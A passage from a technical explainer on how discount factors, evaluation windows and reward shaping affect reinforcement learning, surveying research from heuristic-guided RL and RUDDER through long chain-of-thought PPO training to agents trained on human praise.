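At m = 1 this is the original task, and at m = 0 it is a contextual bandit in which the heuristic supplies all information about the future. In each round of training, the agent acts in the original task and stores each state, action, reward and next state. The method adds (1 − m)γh(s′) to each stored reward, lowers the discount factor to mγ and trains the agent on the altered data. Because m increases slightly each round, the agent relies on the heuristic early in training and ends up optimising the original objective.

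In the walking example, m = 0.5 lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45. Without a heuristic, walking is worth 10 × 0.45⁴, or about 0.41, so the agent takes the reward of 1 instead. With h = V*, the first step earns 0.45 × 7.29 = 3.2805 and leads to a state worth 7.29, so walking is worth 3.2805 + 0.45 × 7.29 = 6.561, exactly as in the original task. If the heuristic is only c × V*, the agent walks when c is above about 0.096, while the fully myopic agent walks only when c is above about 0.152. When m is above about 0.625, the agent walks even if the heuristic is zero everywhere.

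Cheng and colleagues split the policy's total loss into regret, which arises because the agent has not fully solved the altered task, and bias, which arises because the altered task differs from the original. A smaller m makes the altered task easier to learn from limited data but gives errors in h more influence. If h = V*, the bias is zero for every m. It is also zero if h differs from V* by the same amount in every state, including any final state, because the best choice of action depends only on how the states' values compare.

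They illustrate this with a row of ten cells in which the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. Halving the discount factor makes the agent act myopically. They then tried two heuristics at m = 0.5. The value function of a policy that moves at random led the agent to the best policy. The value function of the myopic policy didn't, although that policy earns more than the random one from the starting cell. The random policy's values rise and fall across the row in the same way as the best policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues' planner similarly ranked actions by the results of random play.

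Their analysis also shows that the heuristic shouldn't be too low along the route the best policy takes, or the agent has no reason to follow it. It also shouldn't assign a state more value than any action there can deliver. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if, in every state, some action makes r + γE[h(s′)] at least as large as h(s). The value function of any real policy is improvable. A heuristic that gives the closet a potential of 20 is not, because the closet's only action leads to nothing of value.

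The experiments used simulated robots and soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with 30 random seeds per method. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step until it got there. The heuristic for this task was based mainly on the distance to the target. For four other tasks, in which robots ran, hopped or swam, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on stored episodes to predict returns and used its predictions as the heuristic h. The method learned faster in all five tasks, though the gain was small for the running robot HalfCheetah, and the swimmer's final policy may have been worse.

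Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from the shorter horizon alone. Potential-based shaping with the original discount factor did worse than no shaping at all. According to Cheng and colleagues, this was because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is very sensitive, and because the algorithm kept its long horizon when a shorter one would have been enough. For the one-legged robot Hopper, the best m was about 0.95 throughout training, and performance fell when m rose above 0.98. If the original γ was 0.99, then m = 0.95 shortened the horizon from 100 steps to about 17, which is still far from the single step of γ = 0.

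### Learning the reward from past episodes

If no heuristic is available, a designer can train a network to produce the immediate rewards. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) wanted to maximise the undiscounted total reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps in Hopper. Their learning algorithm, TD3, worked best with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, becoming unstable at higher values and too short-sighted at lower ones. They therefore kept γ at 0.99 and replaced the original reward with one produced by a trained network.

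The agent and a reward network learn together. The agent plays an episode and adds it to a store of past experience. The reward network then compares the real, undiscounted reward totals of pairs of stored episode fragments. It learns to assign rewards r̃ to states and times so that the fragment with the higher real total also has the higher discounted total of r̃. The agent, which never receives the environment's own reward, trains on r̃ with its usual γ. It then plays another episode, and the cycle repeats.

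Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable r̃ exists. One version is the original reward plus (1−γ) times the expected value of the next state under the best policy. The added term is Cheng and colleagues' remainder with the designer's discount factor set to 1. Another version divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, so discounting cancels and every trajectory keeps its correct rank. This second version works in theory for any γ above 0, but at γ = 0.99 it would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000.

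At γ = 0, no reward can rank every trajectory correctly. Suppose an agent can go from A to B and then to C, from A to B and then to D, or from A straight to E, for totals of 2, −1 and 1. A myopic agent counts only its first reward, so it must rank the two routes through B equally, although one is the best of the three and the other is the worst. But an agent can choose well without ranking every trajectory correctly. If r̃ is 2 for B, 1 for E, 2 for C and −1 for D, a myopic agent goes to B and then to C. Tessler and Mannor found the same in a small grid world with a puddle, where the reward for each step is −1, or −0.5 inside the puddle. When γ is below about 0.7, an agent with the original reward stays in the puddle and totals −11 instead of the best possible −6.5. With r̃ computed from their formula, even a myopic agent reaches the goal. The formula requires the best policy's values, and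 the test doesn't show that the reward network can learn them.

The harder test was Hopper, where the network had to learn r̃ from fragments of at most 100 steps. The table gives each setting's average undiscounted score over five training runs.

| γ | Horizon in steps, 1/(1−γ) | Original reward | Tweaked reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full episode | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
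| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

At γ = 0.99, where the algorithm already did best, the tweaked reward raised the score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. With five runs and standard deviations of 246 and 141, this is weak evidence of an improvement. The effect is much clearer at shorter horizons, such as γ = 0.97, where the score more than tripled. But the tweaked reward at γ = 0.97 still did worse than the original reward at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 0.9 it recovered only a small part of the score lost by shortening the horizon. Tessler and Mannor observed that the reward becomes harder to learn as the horizon shrinks. Their method also needs much more computing time, though no additional episodes. Once the network has found a good reward, a designer can reuse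 it.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, go further and aim for a reward for which the expected sum of all later rewards is zero after every action. The value of an action is then its average immediate reward. They give the example of a watch repair workshop deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The price is known, but the repair and delivery costs are not. If the owner adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost straight away, no further cost remains on average, and the owner can decide by averaging over past repairs.

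In this method, the agent first plays complete episodes and records its actions and the return. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, then learns to predict the return at every point of the episode. Each action's new reward is the change it caused in the prediction, so a move that raises the predicted return from 2 to 5 immediately earns 3. These changes telescope, like the bonuses in shaping, so an exact redistribution leaves the episode's total reward unchanged. A learner that counts all rewards in full therefore has the same best policy as before, even if the network credits the wrong steps.

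For an ideal redistribution, Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the expected new reward for an action is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where the Q-values are undiscounted and belong to the agent's current policy. Take the version of the walk in which the agent can also quit for nothing in B, C, D or E, and let it pick every action at random. Leaving A is then worth 0.625, as it was for Laidlaw and colleagues' planner. Each further step doubles the chance of success. On a completed walk, the five new rewards are 0.625, 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which add up to 10. In B, quitting earns −0.625, because it destroys the expectation the agent had built up. For an agent that continues half the time, the expected reward in B is zero, as the method requires.

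In A, however, walking earns 0.625 and taking still earns 1, so a myopic learner at first prefers to take the 1. The new rewards show which action is best if the agent keeps following its current policy, under which it usually quits before reaching the 10. In B, C, D and E, the rewards favour continuing. Once the agent has learned to continue and the network has adjusted its predictions, walking from A earns the full 10. Neither change will happen unless the agent keeps trying the walk in the meantime. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore update the redistribution throughout training. They add that it is difficult to prove that the process ends at the best policy, because it can settle on a worse one.

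"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" argues that ordinary potential-based shaping can still be exponentially slow, because it keeps the original delayed reward and uses a fixed potential, Φ. This criticism applies when the potential is poor. If Φ were exactly the value function of the current policy, the expected sum of later shaped rewards would be zero, as it is in RUDDER's ideal case, because a policy's advantages average to zero in every state. In practice, RUDDER differs because it learns from complete episodes which steps changed the outcome and doesn't need a designer to supply Φ.

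Delay slows a learner with a one-step evaluation window. In the earlier example, where the learner overwrote its old estimates, the reward of 10 first affected the estimate at A on the fifth walk. Most learners move an estimate only part of the way towards each new score. If the learner moves it a tenth of the way, the value of setting out from A starts at zero and reaches only about 0.00007 on the fifth walk. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct such errors can grow exponentially with the delay. They report that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods that wait for the full return, and exponentially faster than reward shaping, tree search and TD(λ), which blends evaluation windows of different lengths. On Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO improved the scores, most of all in games with delayed rewards.

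The redistribution depends on the network crediting the right step, but a network can predict the return accurately without doing so. If the final state records everything that earned points, the network can predict the return from that state alone. Its prediction then jumps at the last step, and the actions that caused the success receive no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. A far-sighted learner would still receive the correct total, but for a myopic one the reward would be as delayed as before.

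## How far ahead should a learner look when its data are limited?

If an agent knows its task exactly, planning with the designer's discount factor never gives a worse policy than planning with a lower one. But most agents have to estimate the task from experience, and then planning less far ahead can lead to better choices, even when those choices are judged with the designer's discount factor. Predictions of distant rewards depend on many estimated steps, and an error in any of them can make a bad plan look good.

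Suppose the prize of 10 in the walking example is there only one time in ten. At γ = 0.9, setting out is then worth 0.656 on average, so the agent should take the reward of 1 instead. But an agent that has tried the walk once and happened to find the prize estimates the walk's value at 6.561 and sets out again. At γ = 0.5, even a certain prize would be worth only 0.625, so the agent takes the 1 whatever it found on its trial walk. The shorter horizon keeps the agent from being misled by one lucky trial, but it also makes the agent miss a prize that is always there, even after finding it many times.

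### Fewer policies to choose from

A machine learning model overfits when it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in its training data and therefore does worse on new data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, argue that a planner can overfit in the same way, and that γ controls the planner's flexibility. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to always take the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions cannot change a myopic agent's policy.

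Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. To prove it, Jiang and colleagues take a task in which some policy is optimal at a low γ and slow it down by adding a fixed probability that the state stays the same on each step. With the right probability, the slowed task ranks the policies at a higher γ just as the original task did at the lower one. Going from γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9, for example, requires a probability of 8/9. If the highest reward isn't available in every state and γ is close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

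To test the idea, they generated 1,000 random tasks of this size. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each task they simulated data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 episodes, with ten random actions per episode, and built a model from the observed rewards and transitions. A planner found the best policy for that model at eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99. They then calculated how much value each policy lost in the true task at γ_eval = 0.99.

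The loss was lowest at an intermediate γ. Averaged over all tasks and data sets, the best γ was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In a related test, raising γ kept improving the policy's value in the estimated model, but its value in the true task rose and then fell, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The planner solved every model exactly, so the advantage of a lower γ did not come from saving computation.

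The low values of γ are partly due to the tasks, though. When every action can move the agent to any of half the states, the action's consequences fade within a few steps, so a short horizon does little harm.

A designer can't measure the loss directly, because that requires the true task. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned on a model built from two of them, and evaluated the resulting policy with γ_eval in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and picked the γ with the best average. None of the fixed values they tried (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation always came close to the best of them. Cross-validation can mislead when the held-out part is small, because a model built from few observations contains too little randomness and may overestimate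 the value of a myopic policy.

The same pattern appeared in a planner that had an exact model but could only sample from it. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks on a map, the planner always earned the most reward when it simulated an intermediate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps grew as the number of simulated runs per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

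### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss. In the form that Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) give in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the loss is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The rewards are known and never negative. The first term, derived earlier, is the loss from using a short horizon with an exact model. It falls as γ rises.

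The second term comes from estimating the transitions, and it rises with γ. The return that follows an action lies between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), so its average over n observations has an error proportional to R_max/((1−γ)√n). These errors can add up over the whole horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. The logarithm accounts for the number of estimates that must all be accurate at once, which depends on the number of candidate policies.

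Jiang and colleagues left open whether that number grows gradually with γ or jumps. For random tasks with ten states and two actions, Arumugam and colleagues kept generating new transition probabilities until 5,000 sets in a row produced no new optimal policy. They found that the number grows gradually, roughly as |Π| = 11e^γ − 10, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. With R_max = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

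| Planning γ | Short-horizon term | Estimation term, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 4.4 | 94.4 | 90.4 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 17.5 | 97.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 440 | 440 | 44 |

With 10,000 observations of each action, the best of these four values is 0.9. With a million, the estimation term is a tenth as large, and the best value is the full 0.99.

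The bound has the right shape but is far too loose to predict the loss. No policy can be worth more than 100 in these tasks, so a limit of 440 rules out no possible loss. In the one task for which Jiang and colleagues plot losses, they were about 5 or less. The formula also gives its lowest limit at γ = 0 whenever n is below about 100, but in their experiment, where n averaged between 2.5 and 25, the best γ was well above zero. A more careful count of the policies would change little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that count. Random sampling can miss policies that are optimal only in unusual tasks, but even counting all 1,024 at γ = 0.99 would raise the limit only from 440 to about 522.

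A shorter horizon isn't the only protection against overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues also had the agent plan as if it would act at random with probability ε on every step. Their limit on the loss this causes with an exact model is

R_max ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))),

which, apart from a factor of γ, is the loss limit for lowering the discount factor to γ(1−ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that would be 0.891. On the same kind of random tasks, the results were almost a mirror image of those for γ. An intermediate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the model became more accurate.

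Knowledge from elsewhere can lengthen the horizon that the data support. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study an agent that faces a series of related tasks. For each new task, it blends the average model from the earlier tasks with what it observes in the new one. The weight on the earlier tasks is

1/(σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1),

where m is the number of observations of each action, t counts the tasks, and σ limits how far any task's transition probabilities differ from the common average. If σ is 0.1 and there have been many tasks, the earlier ones get about 95% of the weight when m is 5 and 67% when m is 50. In a test on random tasks, the researchers gave the agent the true common average. The more weight it put on this average, the longer the best horizon became and the lower the loss.

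### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Many agents learn values directly and never build a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for them, too, lowering γ has the effect of a familiar remedy for overfitting. A learner with a one-step window corrects V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Simple algebra turns this into

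(γ/γ_eval) × [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)].

The bracket contains the usual correction at γ_eval, with a somewhat larger reward, and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty of wV(s)² with w = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) has exactly the same effect as the extra term. Learning at γ = 0.9 when the designer cares about γ_eval = 0.99 is therefore the same as learning at 0.99 with a penalty weight of 0.05, rewards multiplied by 1.1 and a step size multiplied by about 0.91. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and its data cover all states equally, the penalty becomes the standard L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters.

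The equivalence also explains why lowering γ helps less when the data cover the states unevenly. The learner applies the penalty to a state only when that state appears in the data, so rarely visited states get little of it and unvisited states get none. The estimates for these states most need regularizing. Amit and colleagues confirmed the smaller benefit on random tasks in a four-by-four grid, where uneven coverage also made the ordinary L2 penalty less effective.

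Both remedies also helped less when the influence of the starting state faded quickly, because even a short record of experience then represents the whole task fairly well. The researchers cite earlier work which found that such tasks also lose less when a low γ shortens the horizon.

Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots with the TD3 algorithm on at most 200,000 steps of experience, using 20 random seeds per setting. At 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps, lower values generally did better. But results varied widely between robots, and the L2 penalty sometimes helped more than a lower γ and sometimes less. They recommend searching for the best γ separately for each task and amount of data.

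### When the agent sees only part of the state

Looking far ahead can be less useful when an agent is missing information, even if it has plenty of data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* tests this on 10,000 random tasks with ten states each, merging the states into eight, six, four, two or one so that the agent can no longer tell some of them apart. The Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes, tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was always enough to find the best policy.

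This calculation treats the hidden states behind each observation as always equally likely. In a real task, the agent's actions can make some of those states more likely than others, so looking ahead may still matter when the agent can't tell them apart.

The researchers also used PPO to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. They tested five values of γ from 0 to 0.98, added random noise to the sensor readings, and trained ten agents for each combination of γ and noise level. Without noise, agents with γ = 0.98 earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a lower γ, and so a shorter horizon, could do better than those with the highest. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any γ.

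### How long to wait before scoring an action

Instead of lowering γ, a designer can change the evaluation window, which leaves the objective as it was. If Gₖ is the score from k steps of actual reward plus an estimate of the rest, then TD(λ) blends all the windows:

G(λ) = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …).

In an episode of T steps, the full return gets all the remaining weight, λ^(T−1). The average window without such a cut-off is 1/(1−λ) steps, or 20 for λ = 0.95. TD(λ) moves the value estimates towards this blend. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, subtracts V(s₀) from it and uses the result to score the action. The same number also comes from a sum of one-step errors. If dₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is the difference between what the learner expected at step t and what it found one step later, then

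G(λ) − V(s₀) = d₀ + γλd₁ + (γλ)²d₂ + …

Suppose a beginner whose estimates are all zero completes the walk from A, with γ = 0.9. Only the last of the five errors is nonzero, because the beginner did not predict the reward of 10. At λ = 0.95, the first step gets a score of 10 × 0.855⁴, or about 5.34. This is between the 0 it got earlier with a one-step window and the 6.561 it got with a five-step window.

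Choosing a window means trading off bias and variance. Bias is how far the score is off on average, and variance is how much it fluctuates from one episode to the next. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a task lasts five steps, each step pays either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and γ is 1. The true value at the start is 5. If the learner currently estimates every later state at half its true value, a one-step score averages 1 + 2 = 3, which is 2 too low, but only one random reward affects it. The full return is right on average but contains five random rewards.

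| Score | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (λ = 0) | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Three steps | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Full return (λ = 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Blend with λ = 0.75 | −0.97 | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Blend with λ = 0.95 | −0.24 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Here an intermediate window works best, as an intermediate γ did for the planner. As the estimates improve, the bias shrinks while the variance stays the same. Once the estimates are exact, the one-step score is best, because it is right on average and fluctuates least. A designer who doesn't trust the value estimates should therefore wait longer before scoring an action.

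### When the reward is a thousand tokens away

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in reinforcement learning each token counts as an action. Designers usually set γ to 1 and often give a single reward at the end, so the objective counts the final result in full, however long the answer is. With λ = 0.95, however, the result enters the score of a token 100 places earlier with a direct weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and that of a token 1,000 places earlier with a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. This is harmless if the value estimates are exact, because they already include the expected result. If they are wrong, the score of an early token consists almost entirely of their errors.

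*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to reason at length about problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A program checked only the final answer and gave 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. With PPO and λ = 0.95, the answers became much shorter soon after training began and the scores fell.

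They found two causes, both in the network that estimates values. Following common practice, they had started it as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. Such a network tends to score unfinished answers low, so its estimates rise as the answer goes on, and each rise looks like progress. These false gains add up to a larger bonus for early tokens than for late ones, and the researchers blame this for the shrinking answers. The second cause is the weight λ^(distance). With λ = 0.95, the final result also almost disappeared from the targets that the value network learned from for early tokens.

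To correct this, Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on answers from a fixed policy, with the full return as its target. During the main training, they kept λ at 1 for the value network but used a smaller λ to score the policy's actions. They argue that the value network can be trained with λ at 1 because each answer receives only one well-defined reward, whereas returns in robotics and video games are long sums of noisy rewards. Policy updates are more sensitive to variance.

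With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the share of AIME problems solved in a single attempt rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 41.9%. With λ fixed at 1 for the value network, they also tried different values for the policy:

| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Once the estimates were good, the policy therefore did better by blending some of them in than by waiting for the full result. The contribution of the separate λ for the value network is less clear. The researchers report 29.4% for a version without it, which is also their result for a policy λ of 1. They may have set both λ values to 1 in that version, in which case it doesn't show what happens if the value network's λ stays at 0.95.

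A fixed λ gives every answer the same average window, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers at the company ByteDance, make the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l).

The average window is now always 5% of the answer. At 100 tokens λ is 0.8, at 400 it is the familiar 0.95, and at 10,000 it is 0.998. Even in a very long answer, the result still has a direct weight of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the first token's score. The scores of early tokens therefore still depend on the value network, which again learns from the full return.

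The full method in *VAPO* scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Without the length rule it scored 45, and without a separate λ for the value network it scored 33. Without the initial training of that network it scored 11, not far above ordinary PPO's 5. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the tests covered only one model and one exam.

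A learner can also do without a value network. GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples several answers to each question and scores every token by how the final result compares with the group's average. Its window is always the whole answer. This avoids errors from value estimates, but it doesn't show which part of an answer made the difference. Yuan and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method on answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. GRPO solved 38.9% of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, and their method solved 48.8%.

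### Long chains of estimates

If limited data were the only reason to look less far ahead, the need to do so should disappear as data accumulate. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on four very hard simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned entirely from recorded behaviour. Data sets for such work usually contain about a million steps, but they used up to a billion. They also simplified the tasks by removing camera images and any goals that the data didn't cover.

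None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% even as the data grew. Enlarging the networks by up to 35 times, to as many as 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough. Changing the network type, the learning rate or other settings made little difference overall.

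Park and colleagues suspected that the one-step window was causing the problem. When a learner scores an action using its estimate for the next state, the score includes part of that estimate's error, which then carries over to the estimate for the previous state. Over a long task, these errors accumulate. To isolate this effect, they built a combination lock, a row of states with one right action in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and γ is 1.

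One experiment compared DQN with a one-step window and DQN with a 64-step window on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,000 successive estimates with the short window, but only about 64 with the long one. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock grew, and its value estimates had larger errors.

On the robot tasks, too, longer windows substantially improved how well the methods used additional data and in some cases their final performance. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, performed best overall. It shortens the chain of estimates and splits the policy into two parts, one that chooses intermediate goals and one that acts to reach them.

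The "horizon reduction" in the paper's title therefore differs from lowering γ. Both learners on the combination lock had the same fully far-sighted objective, and the better one waited longer before it scored an action. The results are also compatible with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that more data justify a longer optimisation horizon. Their planner solved its estimated model exactly, so its errors came only from the data. A network trained on its own estimates adds errors that more data may not remove.

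A long window also has a drawback when an agent learns from recorded behaviour, because a blunder lowers the 64-step score of a good move made shortly before it. Park and colleagues avoided this problem on the combination lock by using data in which both windows lead to the same correct values, but recordings of ordinary behaviour may not have this property.

When experience is plentiful, a learner can use a very long optimisation horizon, as the older system OpenAI Five did. Its five networks played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to invade each other's base and which lasts about 40 minutes on average. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), its discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. This gave it a horizon of 6,300 steps, or nearly 14 minutes of play, and put more weight on destroying towers and winning than on quick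 gains such as kills. Amit and colleagues note that OpenAI raised γ on a schedule during training, so the agents began with a shorter horizon. Corrections to the networks' memory reached back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, but the agents could still learn long plans because their value estimates carried information about later rewards back to earlier moments.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. The system trained for several months on thousands of graphics processors by playing against current and past versions of itself, and few designers can generate that much experience.

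## Should an agent look ahead when a person supplies the reward?

An agent that learns from a person's praise and blame gets far less feedback than OpenAI Five got from its simulated games, and this alone favours a shorter horizon. A far-sighted agent may also misinterpret the feedback, because it treats praise as reward to accumulate over time, when the trainer may only have meant that the last action was good.

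TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, takes praise in the second sense. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward and another for punishment, which count as 1 and −1. People react with a delay, so TAMER divides each key press among the agent's last few actions. It then fits a model R̂(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

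a = argmax R̂(s, a).

With γ = 0, the agent ignores all later feedback. It only has to learn to predict the person's immediate feedback from examples, which is much easier than estimating long-run returns. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a deep network to make this prediction and trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. After 15 minutes of feedback, it played better than humans. They report that several standard deep learning agents scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after training for days.

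In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) were the first to point out that everyone who had trained agents with human reward had used a short horizon. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. With human trainers, researchers had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One project had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers to get their discount factors.

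### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Knox and Stone's explanation starts from the fact that people give more praise than blame. In an earlier study by other researchers, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Among 46 of Knox and Stone's own trainers, who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car, 45 gave more praise than blame and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game, but their trainers still gave them more praise than blame.

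Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to walk down a corridor from cell 1 to cell 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The trainer gives 1 for the step from cell 1 to cell 2, 5 for the step into the goal, and −0.5 for a step back from cell 2 to cell 1. A robot in cell 2 can finish and get 5, or it can walk back and forth forever. Each round trip gives −0.5 and then 1, so the endless walk is worth

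(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

The value of the walk is −0.5 at γ = 0, about 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and about 24.6 at γ = 0.99. Above γ ≈ 0.954, the robot never enters the goal. At γ = 1 the walk has infinite value, so no finite reward for reaching the goal would be large enough to make the robot enter it. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit". The circling bicycle had the same problem, but a programmer could correct its bonus. Here the trainer would have to make sure that no loop anywhere in the task earns more praise than blame, which Knox and Stone think may be very unnatural for people.

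They tested this first on mountain car, in which a car must roll back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used 19 models of trainers' feedback from an earlier TAMER study, each as a fixed reward function. With each model, they trained agents for 4,000 episodes at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1, cutting off every episode after 400 steps. Agents performed best at low γ. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible score, and with γ = 1 all 19 did. These scores were not due to a failure to maximise reward, since for every model the agent with γ = 1 collected more reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0. However, the trainers had been teaching myopic agents and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones.

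In a second experiment, each trainer therefore taught an agent that was already using the γ under test. The task was a grid of 30 cells in which the shortest path to the goal took 19 steps. The agents used VI-TAMER, which fits the same feedback model as TAMER but also uses it to plan ahead. It plans by updating the value of every cell about 40 times per step, using the latest predictions of the trainer's feedback. The agent acted almost optimally for the current model, so a bad result could be attributed to the objective. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

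Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. With only 7 to 10 trainers at each value, the drop from 0 to 0.7 was not statistically significant, but the drops from 0 to 0.9 and from 0 to 1 were. Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83.3%) gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, although the article's overview puts the figure at 86.6%. Knox and Stone's earlier paper on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also gives the count as 35. Some trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive circuit.

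### Sending the agent back to the start

When the agent reaches the goal, it loses all the praise it could still have collected. Knox and Stone removed this loss by making the task continuing, so that the agent goes from the goal straight back to the start and keeps earning rewards. In the corridor, a robot that always heads for the goal now earns rewards that alternate between 5 and 1. From cell 2, these are worth (5 + γ)/(1 − γ²), which is more than the endless walk is worth for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, heading for the goal is worth about 301 and the endless walk about 24.6. If a generous trainer adds the same amount to every reward, both values rise equally and the choice doesn't change.

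Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents with γ = 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, though it was not significantly higher than the rates for γ = 0, 0.7 or 0.9. They say this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human feedback.

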